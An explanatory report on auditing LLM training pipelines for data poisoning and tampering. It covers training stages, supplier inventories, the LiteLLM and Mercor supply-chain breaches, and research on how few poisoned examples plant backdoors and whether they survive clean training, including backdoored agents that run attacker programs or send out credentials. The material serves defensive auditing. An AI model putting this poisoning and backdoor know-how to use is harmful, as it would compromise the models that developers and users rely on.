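# Auditing Multi-Stage AI Training Pipelines for Data Poisoning and Tampering

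## How a language model is trained, and what it means to compromise the process

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model in several stages. The training text comes largely from outside sources: websites, data vendors, public collections and, increasingly, other language models. The training pipeline consists of all these stages and the data, models, graders and code used in them. Somebody who can change one of those inputs may be able to change how the finished model behaves, and auditing the pipeline means finding out whether anybody has done so.

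Developers of open-weight models usually release only the final weights. The Allen Institute for AI also published the data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) for every stage of a model family with versions of 7 billion and 32 billion weights (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The 7-billion version that reasons step by step before it answers is trained in the following stages.

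| Stage | One item of data | Amount | Training starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | a web page, paper or code file | about 5.9 trillion tokens | random weights |
| Midtraining | selected text, heavy in mathematics, code and questions with answers | 100 billion tokens | the pretrained model |
| Long-context extension | longer documents, many of them academic papers | 50 billion tokens | the midtrained model |
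| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | a prompt with an answer to imitate | 2,268,468 examples | the extended base model |
| Preference training | a prompt with a better and a worse answer | 200,000 pairs | the SFT model |
| Reinforcement learning | a prompt with a way of checking the answer | 104,869 prompts | the preference-trained model |

The first three rows produce the base model. The last three are post-training.

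### Pretraining

In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in running text. This turns random weights into a model with broad knowledge and some skill at reasoning, but no particular tendency to answer questions or refuse requests. Pretraining also uses most of the computing, over 90% in Olmo 3's case.

The training data is too large for people to read in full. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents and still had 9.7 billion after automatic filtering and the removal of duplicates. Base training and post-training are also less distinct than the table suggests, because the developers deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare the model for later stages. An auditor who looks for suspicious instructions only in the post-training sets would miss any in the midtraining data.

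### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT teaches the model to answer. Each example pairs a prompt x with an answer y, and training minimises this loss, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer and E is the average over the dataset:

SFT loss = −E[ log π(y | x) ]

The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to the dataset's answers, so training makes the model imitate them. The loss does not measure whether those answers are true or decent.

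The source of the example answers used in training has changed. For the InstructGPT models in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), hired labelers wrote the demonstrations. For Olmo 3, other developers' models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of them. Developers also reuse each other's training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects a model's behaviour, used an Olmo 3 post-training mix of 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs for its own models. Such reuse can also spread a fault in a public dataset.

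### Preference training

Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one. Preference data records these judgements, and developers use it in two ways.

The older way trains a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score r(x, y). With y⁺ for the better answer and y⁻ for the worse one, the loss is:

Reward-model loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small only when the reward model scores the better answer clearly above the worse one. It is about 0.13 if the better answer scores 2 points higher, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. If someone swaps the two labels on a pair, the same loss trains the model to score the worse answer higher.

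The language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning method called PPO adjusts the weights to

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The second term measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model π₀, and β controls how strongly that distance is penalized. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind that the reward model scores accurately.

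Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can pursue the same goal without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains directly on the pairs:

DPO loss = −E[ log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ) ]

Training makes the better answer more likely, and the worse one less likely, than under the reference model. It makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

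"Preference" data may not record human preferences. For Olmo 3's reasoning model, no person compared the answers. The developers took the better answer in each pair from a large model (Qwen 3 32B) and the worse one from a small model of the same family (Qwen 3 0.6B). They filtered the better answers by topic and for mentions of other models, but left the worse ones unfiltered, reasoning that a wrong answer may still provide a useful contrast. This is sensible for quality, but it matters to an auditor because one answer in every pair never went through those filters.

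### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

In the last stage, each training example consists of a prompt and a way to grade answers to it. A mathematics problem comes with a reference answer, a programming task with test cases, and a formatting instruction with a small program that checks compliance. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. For example, if right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight get the same score, the group has no effect on training.

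An auditor can inspect the prompts and graders before training starts. During training, a generator writes answers to the prompts while a trainer updates the weights. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, describes this setup. An auditor can inspect the answers afterwards only if the developer saves them.

Rule-based grading leaves an attacker no preference labels to corrupt, so Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, regard this stage as naturally resistant. But an attacker could still corrupt the answer keys and test cases. In Olmo 3, about a fifth of the prompts (21,387 of 104,869) are general chat, and another language model grades the responses to these instead of rules.

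Benchmark scores can fall as well as rise between training stages. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 83.9 on a test of instruction-following after SFT, 80.6 after DPO, and 89.0 after reinforcement learning, while its score on a mathematics test rose at each stage. A drop after one stage is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

### What each stage inherits

DPO and PPO both take the previous stage's model as the reference π₀, and both normally start from a copy of it. What this implies is visible in the ideal solution of the PPO objective, which Rafailov and colleagues derive:

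π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. If two answers have the same reward, their exponential factors are equal, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the new model as in the reference model. Suppose tampered SFT data has made a bad answer ten times as likely as a good one. If the reward model gives both the same score, the ratio stays at ten to one. To make them equally likely, the good answer must score higher by β · ln 10, or about 0.23 when β is 0.1. Real training only approximates this solution, and whether a given backdoor survives clean preference training has to be tested by experiment.

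Later stages can also inherit tampering in less obvious ways. OpenAI built InstructGPT's reward model from the SFT model, so tampering at SFT could affect both the reward model and the model being trained. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning drops the penalty term but still starts from the DPO checkpoint. In the 7-billion-parameter version, that checkpoint also helped to choose the data. The developers had it attempt every prompt eight times and discarded the prompts it solved more than 62.5% of the time. They then used the filtered set as the starting point for the 32-billion-parameter model's training data, so the smaller model's checkpoint influenced what the larger model was trained on.

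*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the later stages of training for the older OLMo 2 1B model as a chain of five runs, each starting where the previous one ended. The first run also carried over the optimizer's state, a record of recent updates that steers the next ones. The starting learning rate, which roughly sets how far one step moves the weights, was about 150 times lower in the last run than in the first, so the late stages make small changes per step to the model that the early ones produced.

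Pipelines can also branch. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Olmo 3's reasoning and instruction-following models share one SFT stage before their training diverges, so a problem introduced at that stage would affect both.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. For example, someone at a data vendor might alter 50 of the 10,000 SFT examples a company uses to train a cooking assistant, so that the assistant recommends a certain brand of olive oil whenever a question mentions a picnic.

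This is a backdoor, which is behaviour that the attacker chose and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Here the trigger is the mention of a picnic, but it can be any word, phrase or whole situation. The company asks the finished assistant 200 questions about picnics, and the assistant recommends the brand in 150 of its answers, an attack success rate of 75%. The company should also ask 200 questions that don't mention picnics. If the brand appears in only 4 of those answers, ordinary use will reveal very little. If the vendor's employee had made the assistant recommend the brand all the time, that would be poisoning without a backdoor, and it would be much easier to notice.

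The poison rate is the share of examples in a stated set that are poisoned, so it depends on which set is used. The 50 examples are 0.5% of the SFT data, but if only 400 examples mention picnics, including those 50, they are also 12.5% of the picnic examples. Published rates also use different sets. Sanderson and colleagues define the rate as a share of the stage's dataset, but in their SFT experiments they calculate it as a share of the 4,500 examples, out of 24,500, in which the model refuses a harmful request. Their "2%" is 90 examples, or 0.37% of the full set.

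Olmo 3's developers repeat the web pages that their quality classifier rates highest, up to seven times in the example they give. A poisoned page that scores well can therefore make up a larger share of the training data than of the crawl.

### Alteration, theft and bad data

Information security distinguishes confidentiality, which is protection against unauthorized viewing or copying, from integrity, which is protection against unauthorized alteration. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies this distinction to AI and defines integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". A thief who copies a model's weights does not change the model. An attacker can poison a model without ever seeing its weights, by getting text into its training data, so defences against theft give little assurance against tampering.

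Banerjee and Aarne also worry about an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and swaps it in for the real one. Inspecting the datasets would not reveal the swap. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in ordinary performance tests, whereas a backdoor can stay inactive during them.

Poor data can produce the same symptoms without an attacker. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, reserve the word "attack" for intentional acts and note that a weakness can also come to light by accident. Olmo 3 is a mild example of poor data without an attack. Some of its SFT answers were written by other models and still identified the assistant as one of those models. The developers removed these answers, along with irrelevant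 prompts, before training the 32-billion-parameter version. The resulting set has 14,552 fewer examples than its predecessor.

Small, targeted additions can also be legitimate. The same SFT data includes 290 "identity prompts", about 0.013% of the set, which the developers added openly. The same share would look alarming if an outsider had secretly added the prompts to teach the model something else. The difference is whether the person who added the data had the authority to do so, which an auditor cannot determine from the text.

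### What an audit has to decide

An audit has to establish whether someone changed the model without authorization, which input introduced the change, and how confident the auditor can be in both answers.

An auditor may find a backdoor without being able to say how it got in, or find tampered data that had no effect on the model. Planted text may have no effect because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, an outsider who puts it on the web cannot control whether it survives filtering. An auditor can use records and signatures to show that a file changed, but needs tests or further training to show that the change altered the model.

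Confidence in an examination's result depends on how good the examination is and how likely tampering was beforehand. Suppose, hypothetically, that an auditor puts the chance of a backdoor at 5%, and that the examination catches 60% of backdoors and raises a false alarm on 2% of clean models. An alarm raises the chance to about 61%, which justifies searching for the source but doesn't prove there is a backdoor. If the result is clean, the chance falls to about 2%, which is reassuring but doesn't rule one out. The 60% is the least reliable of these numbers, because testers usually measure it on backdoors they planted themselves, and a real attacker may have built a different kind.

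## Listing every input and who supplied it

To trace a change in a model to the input that caused it, an auditor first needs a complete list of inputs. It is better to start from the training runs than from purchase records, because developers pay nothing for most code packages and public datasets and have no contracts with their suppliers' suppliers. For each run that contributed to the finished model, the auditor lists every file the run read, every model it loaded or called, every package on the machines, and every account that could control those machines. The auditor then asks what went into each item, and repeats the question until the answer is either original material or "unknown".

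The list should cover eight kinds of input:

- datasets for every training stage, with the filters that selected their contents;
- the base model, including the files that convert text into tokens;
- teacher models, which write answers for another model to imitate;
- graders, such as answer keys, test cases and language models that score answers;
- reward models, with the preference data and starting model behind each one;
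- reinforcement-learning environments, which combine a task with its tools, files and grader;
- code packages, including those that other packages install automatically;
- compute providers, and anyone else who administers the machines or storage.

The auditor should list each "unknown" as its own entry, because a later reader may assume that a blank means there was nothing to find.

### An example pipeline

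The pipeline in this table is invented and used only for worked examples. In it, a company builds an assistant on another developer's base model and gets its post-training inputs from four other suppliers.

| Input | Amount | Direct supplier | What it depends on | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | one set of weights | another developer | that developer's data, code and staff | start of post-training |
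| SFT examples | 20,000 | vendor A | A's hired writers | SFT |
| SFT examples | 5,000 | teacher model B | the company's prompts and B's own training | SFT |
| Preference pairs | 40,000 | vendor C | C's annotators, and teacher model B, which wrote the better answer in 30,000 pairs | preference training |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | 2,000 | vendor D | D's engineers and public code packages | reinforcement learning |

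A list of direct contracts would show teacher model B as the source of 5,000 SFT examples, a fifth of the SFT set, but would omit the 30,000 answers B generated for vendor C. The company can learn about those only by asking C how it made the pairs. If the company stopped trusting B and removed only the 5,000 SFT examples, about 86% of B's answers (30,000 of 35,000) would remain in the training data.

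### What to record for each input

Six fields are enough to make the list useful in an investigation. The company might fill them in like this for vendor C's data.

| Field | Entry for vendor C's preference pairs |
|---|---|
| Source | vendor C, by upload to the company's storage |
| Version | second delivery, which replaced a smaller first one |
| Hash | one for the file as delivered, another for the file after the company's own filtering |
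| Who could write to it | C's annotators and engineers, two of the company's data engineers, the account that runs the filtering program |
| Derived from | prompts by C's staff; better answers by teacher model B (30,000 pairs) and hired writers (10,000); worse answers by a small public model |
| Runs that used it | both preference-training runs, including one that the company abandoned |

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, so matching hashes show that two copies are the same, but not that the original was sound. The company needs a hash for each version of the file because filtering legitimately changes the contents, and an attacker with access to the filtering program could make other changes during that step.

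The field for write access is the hardest to complete. It should include automated accounts and stored access keys as well as people. The last field lets auditors trace a suspicious model back to its inputs and a bad input forward to every model that used it. Somebody still has to collect all this information, but software bills of materials offer a standard format for much of it, and signatures can protect it.

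### Answers written by a teacher model

Synthetic answers need close checking even when they look clean, because SFT trains a model to repeat its teacher's consistent mistakes. The faulty answers in Olmo 3's data could be identified because they contained the names of other models, but a wrong medical conversion or a slight preference for one company's products would have no such marker.

Suppose that teacher model B in the example pipeline gets a certain kind of question wrong, and that such questions make up 2% of the prompts in every dataset. B then contributes 100 wrong answers to the SFT set, or 0.4% of its 25,000 examples. It also contributes 600 wrong answers to vendor C's preference pairs, each marked as the better answer in its pair. Preference training would then strengthen a mistake that SFT had introduced. Comparing C's data with B's SFT examples would not reveal the mistake,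 because both would contain it.

A deliberate backdoor in the teacher is harder to trace. It reaches the training data most directly when some prompts contain the trigger, so the record should include both who chose the prompts and who ran the teacher.

The record should give the teacher model's exact version, the provider, the dates of use, the prompts and any later filtering. The model's public name is not enough, because the provider can change the model behind it. If the developer saved the teacher's raw answers, an auditor can still examine them after the provider withdraws the model.

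### Datasets built from other datasets

Public post-training datasets have a similar problem, since their builders often assemble them from earlier ones. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced this ancestry for 83 widely used datasets covering mathematics, code, science and general conversation. Their system uses language models to read each dataset's documentation, papers, code repositories and blog posts. It records each source it identifies, how the builders used it, the supporting text and a confidence level, then repeats the process for each source. People review low-confidence links, and the system discards any link whose supposed ancestor is newer than its descendant.

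Tracing the 83 datasets back to their sources produced a network of 430 datasets joined by 971 links. A few sources recur throughout it. Nineteen datasets draw directly on hendrycks_math, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and fourteen draw directly on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. A fault in either could reach many datasets whose names don't show the connection.

*OpenDataArena* (OpenDataArena Team, 2025) had earlier traced 70 datasets to a network of 411 with 941 links. Both studies come from the same laboratory in Shanghai and use much the same method, so the later one is not independent confirmation of the earlier one. Their average chain depths for mathematics also differ, at 5.18 in the earlier study and 2.92 in the later one, which suggests that depth depends heavily on how researchers select and count. The finding that datasets share many ancestors does not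 rely on those averages.

Test questions can leak into training sets through these links. Caco-1.3M, a mathematics training set, contains 1,672 of the 4,406 questions in the Omni-MATH benchmark, or 38%. Li and colleagues found that it inherited them from two intermediate datasets that had included Omni-MATH directly. They found leaks of this kind in 19 datasets across five benchmarks. UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, contains 811 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

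These questions are useful evidence even if nobody planted them. They are known text that several builders passed on without removing, and poisoned text could spread the same way. However, builders who screen for harmful or odd answers might remove a poisoned example but keep an ordinary mathematics problem.

How a builder reuses a dataset also affects what survives. Li and colleagues distinguish five ways:

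- copying examples unchanged;
- rewriting the questions;
- keeping the questions while a stronger model writes new answers;
- using examples as seeds for new ones;
- combining several examples into one.

Copying a dataset also copies any poison in it. Generating new answers to its questions would remove a poisoned answer but leave a trigger in the question intact. If an inventory lists only "based on dataset X", an auditor cannot determine which of these happened. When the documentation is that vague, the tracing system records either a best guess at the link or copying.

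A training set can also contain the same examples twice if the datasets combined in it share a source. Open-instruct-v1 includes self_instruct directly and again through Alpaca, which drew on it. Exact duplicates of this kind account for 46% of open-instruct-v1. Seventeen of the 83 datasets had duplication rates above 1%. If an attacker had poisoned the shared source, a model trained on such a set would be trained on the poisoned examples more often than the builder intended.

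Tracing works even when text has been rewritten too heavily for text matching to find its source. But it depends on what builders disclose, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot recover a concealed source. In their network, 212 of the 430 datasets have no recorded ancestor. Some of those are original work and others may be undocumented, so an inventory should list their ancestry as "unknown" until someone confirms that they have none. Text matching can find some of the overlaps that the documents leave out.

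### The LiteLLM and Mercor incident

Code also depends on inputs from other suppliers. LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that connects programs to AI models. In March 2026, attackers compromised it through one of its suppliers, and a company that provides training data to leading AI developers was among those affected.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically when building its software. They had compromised Trivy about a week earlier, according to SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. LiteLLM had not pinned the scanner to a fixed version, so the build could pick up a compromised one without anyone choosing it. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, give their understanding of what followed. All the build steps shared one environment, which also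 held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The compromised scanner could read those credentials, and the attackers obtained them.

On March 24 at 10:39 UTC, a malicious version of LiteLLM (1.82.7) appeared on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. A second (1.82.8) followed soon after. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code looked for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to an outside domain. Some victims had LiteLLM only because another package they used had installed it. The project's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software with its dependencies pinned, was unaffected.

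SecurityWeek dates the incident to March 27, but LiteLLM and Integrity360 both give March 24. LiteLLM says the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, while Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts PyPI's quarantine at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload. An auditor would be safer using the longer window in LiteLLM's advice to users, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC. LiteLLM also published scripts that search build logs for the two bad versions. A developer whose inventory links package versions to training runs could do a similar search for models trained with either version.

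Mercor recruits experts to help produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which puts it in much the same position as vendors A and C in the example pipeline. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), an update for the SANS security institute, identified Mercor as the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being a victim of the campaign. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack, and said it had contained the incident and begun an investigation with outside experts.

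The larger claims came from Lapsus$, an extortion group that said it held about four terabytes of Mercor's data. Hartman breaks this down as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* gives the claim as hundreds of gigabytes. Lapsus$ published samples, but according to teiss' *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, nobody had independently verified the extent or authenticity of the data, and Mercor had not confirmed a link between its breach and the group's claims. It is also uncertain how the attackers got into Mercor's systems. Hartman reports that they used a compromised credential for Tailscale, a private-network service.

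It is even less clear whether the intruders reached AI developers' training data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, attributes that possibility to unconfirmed online reports. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships*, presents the exposure as fact, with more confidence than the earlier reporting supports. The entry also reports that Meta halted its work with Mercor.

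All these accounts describe theft or exposure, and none reports that anyone altered training data. This does not rule out tampering, because some credentials that let a thief read a dataset also allow changes to it. A Mercor customer could check for changes by comparing its current files with hashes recorded before March 24. For data delivered later, the customer would need Mercor's records of who had changed what.

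Estimates of the attack's scale also measure different things. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that the releases "may have exposed" credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. The Russian magazine Xakep's *В Австралии арестовали двух участников хак-группы TeamPCP* (2026) cites an estimate by the security firms CloudSEK and Hudson Rock that the attackers took secrets from 434,000 automated build pipelines. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that Australian police put the entire campaign, including the LiteLLM attack, at more than 1,000 organisations and 500,000 stolen credentials. None of these figures is a count of organisations that have confirmed a breach.

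In August the police charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP, the group investigators link to the campaign. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, quoted in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026), the group plants malware in a tool for programmers, steals credentials from programmers who use it, and then publishes malicious versions of the tools those programmers maintain. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted by Help Net Security, considered the group "not especially sophisticated". An auditor should not assume that only a government could reach a training-data vendor this way.

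LiteLLM suffered a second compromise in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to May 27, when a file in a public repository exposed the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. Staff removed the file but never revoked the key. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation. With that token, the attacker could change any of the project's repositories. The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens as well.

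On October 21 the attacker redirected the release system to a malicious copy of the code, started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. This time the project's Docker images were affected too. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads and reports that no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. An inventory that listed only LiteLLM's release engineers under "who could write to it" would have missed the agent platform that held the owner's token.

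### Ranking suppliers by trust

An auditor rarely has time to investigate every supplier equally, so it helps to use access, vetting and replaceability to decide which to investigate first. Access means what the supplier could change, at which stages, and whether its code runs on the developer's machines. Vetting means what the developer has checked about the supplier's people, methods and sources. Replaceability means how easily the developer could get the same input elsewhere.

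Auditors should rank inputs first by how much access the supplier has and then by how well the supplier was vetted, because a poorly vetted supplier with little access can do less damage than a moderately vetted one with a great deal. Replaceability can settle ties, since an input that is easy to replace is easier to test against an alternative, and a developer with no alternative has a reason to accept weak assurances. Auditors should not add up scores for all three, because tampered data is just as harmful when it is easy to replace.

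With some invented facts about vetting, the example pipeline might give this order.

| Order | Supplier | Access | Vetting | Replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base-model developer | high: all post-training starts from its weights | low: its training data is unpublished | hard: the company would have to repeat all post-training |
| 2 | Teacher model B | high: 35,000 answers across two stages | low: the company cannot inspect its weights | moderate: C would have to remake 30,000 pairs |
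| 3 | Vendor D | high: its code runs during training and sets rewards | moderate: engineers have read a sample | hard: few vendors build such environments |
| 4 | Vendor C | moderate: 40,000 pairs at one stage | moderate: it disclosed its sources when asked | moderate |
| 5 | Vendor A | moderate: 20,000 examples at one stage | high: the company knows the writers and reviews their work | easy |

Teacher model B would rank lower if the company had counted only the model's 5,000 SFT examples. The ranking is a judgement about where to look first, not an estimate of how likely an attack is or how much poison it would need.

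Reputation is a poor substitute for any of these considerations. Trivy was a security product, but it was dangerous because it ran alongside LiteLLM's release credentials. Vetting also goes out of date. By March 31, investigators led by the security firm Mandiant had checked LiteLLM's earlier releases and, according to Hartman, found no further compromised versions. The key behind the October attack became public two months later.

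## Estimating what one compromised supplier could do

How much a compromised supplier could achieve depends on how many poisoned items it takes to create a backdoor and whether the backdoor survives later clean training. Experimental results are fairly consistent on the number of items needed but vary widely on survival.

### How many poisoned items are enough

Earlier experiments on poisoning pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models would be hard to poison, because 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the model and its dataset grew.

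The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each dataset had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random, and they ran every combination three times, for 72 models. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions.

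The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text by more than 50. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, so gibberish scores high. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor was about as strong in the largest model as in the smallest, even though the poisoned share of the training data was more than twenty times smaller.

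Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They also gave GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that switched its answers from English to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate made more difference than the size of the dataset. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

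These counts may not apply to other attacks or models. Producing gibberish and switching language are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex ones may need more data. They also used much less clean text per weight than some developers do. The 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, or about 840 per weight, whereas the highest ratio in the experiment was about 40.

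### Why the count matters more than the percentage

If the number of poisoned items determines whether an attack succeeds, limiting each supplier's share of the data gives little protection. A company that limits each vendor to 1% of a million SFT examples could still take 10,000 from a compromised one, over a hundred times as many as the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo needed.

Reading a random sample also becomes less useful as the dataset grows. Suppose 250 documents are poisoned, and a reviewer who would recognise any of them reads 10,000 documents chosen at random. The reviewer has about a 92% chance of finding at least one in a dataset of one million documents, but only about a 2.5% chance in a dataset of 100 million.

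The percentage of training data that is poisoned still matters for sabotage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how poisoned pretraining data worsens a model's predictions on clean text, and finds that the damage grows roughly as a power of the poison rate. An attacker who wants to make a model generally worse therefore needs more poison as the dataset grows, though one who wants a narrow backdoor may not.

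Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and every prompt included the same user name. A second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained that name and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

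They suggest that contrast explains this. In the poisoned lists the name and the task always occur together, so nothing ties the German to the name specifically. The clean lists have the same task without the name or the German influence. The effect does not depend on answers from a related model. When the poisoned answers were copied from an old book, adding clean examples still raised the success rate from about 8% to 72%. Clarke and colleagues still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, so their result is compatible with a fixed count. But it means that an auditor who trains a test model on one supplier's data alone could find no backdoor, even if the same data would create one in the full mix.

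### Whether a backdoor survives clean training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an early and much-cited study of backdoor survival, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family and then gave it standard safety training. The backdoors survived, particularly in larger models, according to Souly and colleagues' summary. Hubinger and colleagues installed the backdoors by fine-tuning, so their result left open whether poisoned pretraining data could also produce backdoors that survive safety training.

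In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor, planted through pretraining data, that made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, or about 500,000 documents. They then used clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer.

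They tested two kinds of trigger. One was an ordinary kind of file path, which users might put in a request without any help from the attacker. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. After all the post-training, attacks on a model with 4 billion weights succeeded 92.7% of the time with the file path and 10.5% of the time with the rare string.

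Those figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the malicious command. This measure is reasonable for an agent that many people use, but it makes a weak backdoor look strong. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, the score would be about 81%. The two success rates per attempt were 50.9% and 1.8%.

The backdoor was often harder to detect before post-training than after. With the file-path trigger, the average score of the 1.7-billion-weight models rose from 2.9% after pretraining to 55.9% after SFT, because a base model has not yet learned the format of a conversation. A company that tested a base model only when it arrived could miss such a backdoor. General benchmarks would not help, since the poisoned models scored within a point of the clean ones. The final success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to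 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Whether it keeps rising in much larger models is unknown.

Hu and colleagues then tested the rare-string trigger with less poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the finished 4-billion-weight agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts with the trigger, and never without it. With twenty times as many documents, the figure was 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers attribute the lower rate with more poison to noise. A trace of a backdoor can evidently survive at this level, but the attack was not dependable. The researchers did not repeat this test with the much stronger file-path trigger.

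The developer of a base model can train a backdoor directly into the weights, so it doesn't need to poison a dataset. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker does this to three coding models, and another developer, unaware of the backdoor, trains them further on clean data. The backdoor makes a coding agent send a file of credentials to the attacker.

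| Model size | Before clean training | After clean SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. Each percentage comes from 100 tests, so a one-point difference is a single test. In a variant that placed the trigger earlier in the agent's work, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but Zhan and colleagues do not know whether such increases are reproducible. The table's results are for a backdoor that nobody had tried to make durable. Zhan and colleagues also show that a determined attacker can achieve a considerably higher success rate, so 20% is not an upper limit.

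Compute providers can change weights too. In decentralised post-training, several participants each hold some of the model's layers and pass intermediate results to one another. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) gave an attacker one quarter of the layers of a 1-billion-weight Llama model while the group fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker could edit its own layers, but could not change the dataset or read the prompts and answers. It also had to know the group's base model and which of the layers were its own.

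The resulting model complied with 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. A model from clean fine-tuning complied with about 20%, so the attack caused only part of the 94%. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of requests. Nothing in the finance dataset was wrong, so an auditor could have read every example without finding a problem.

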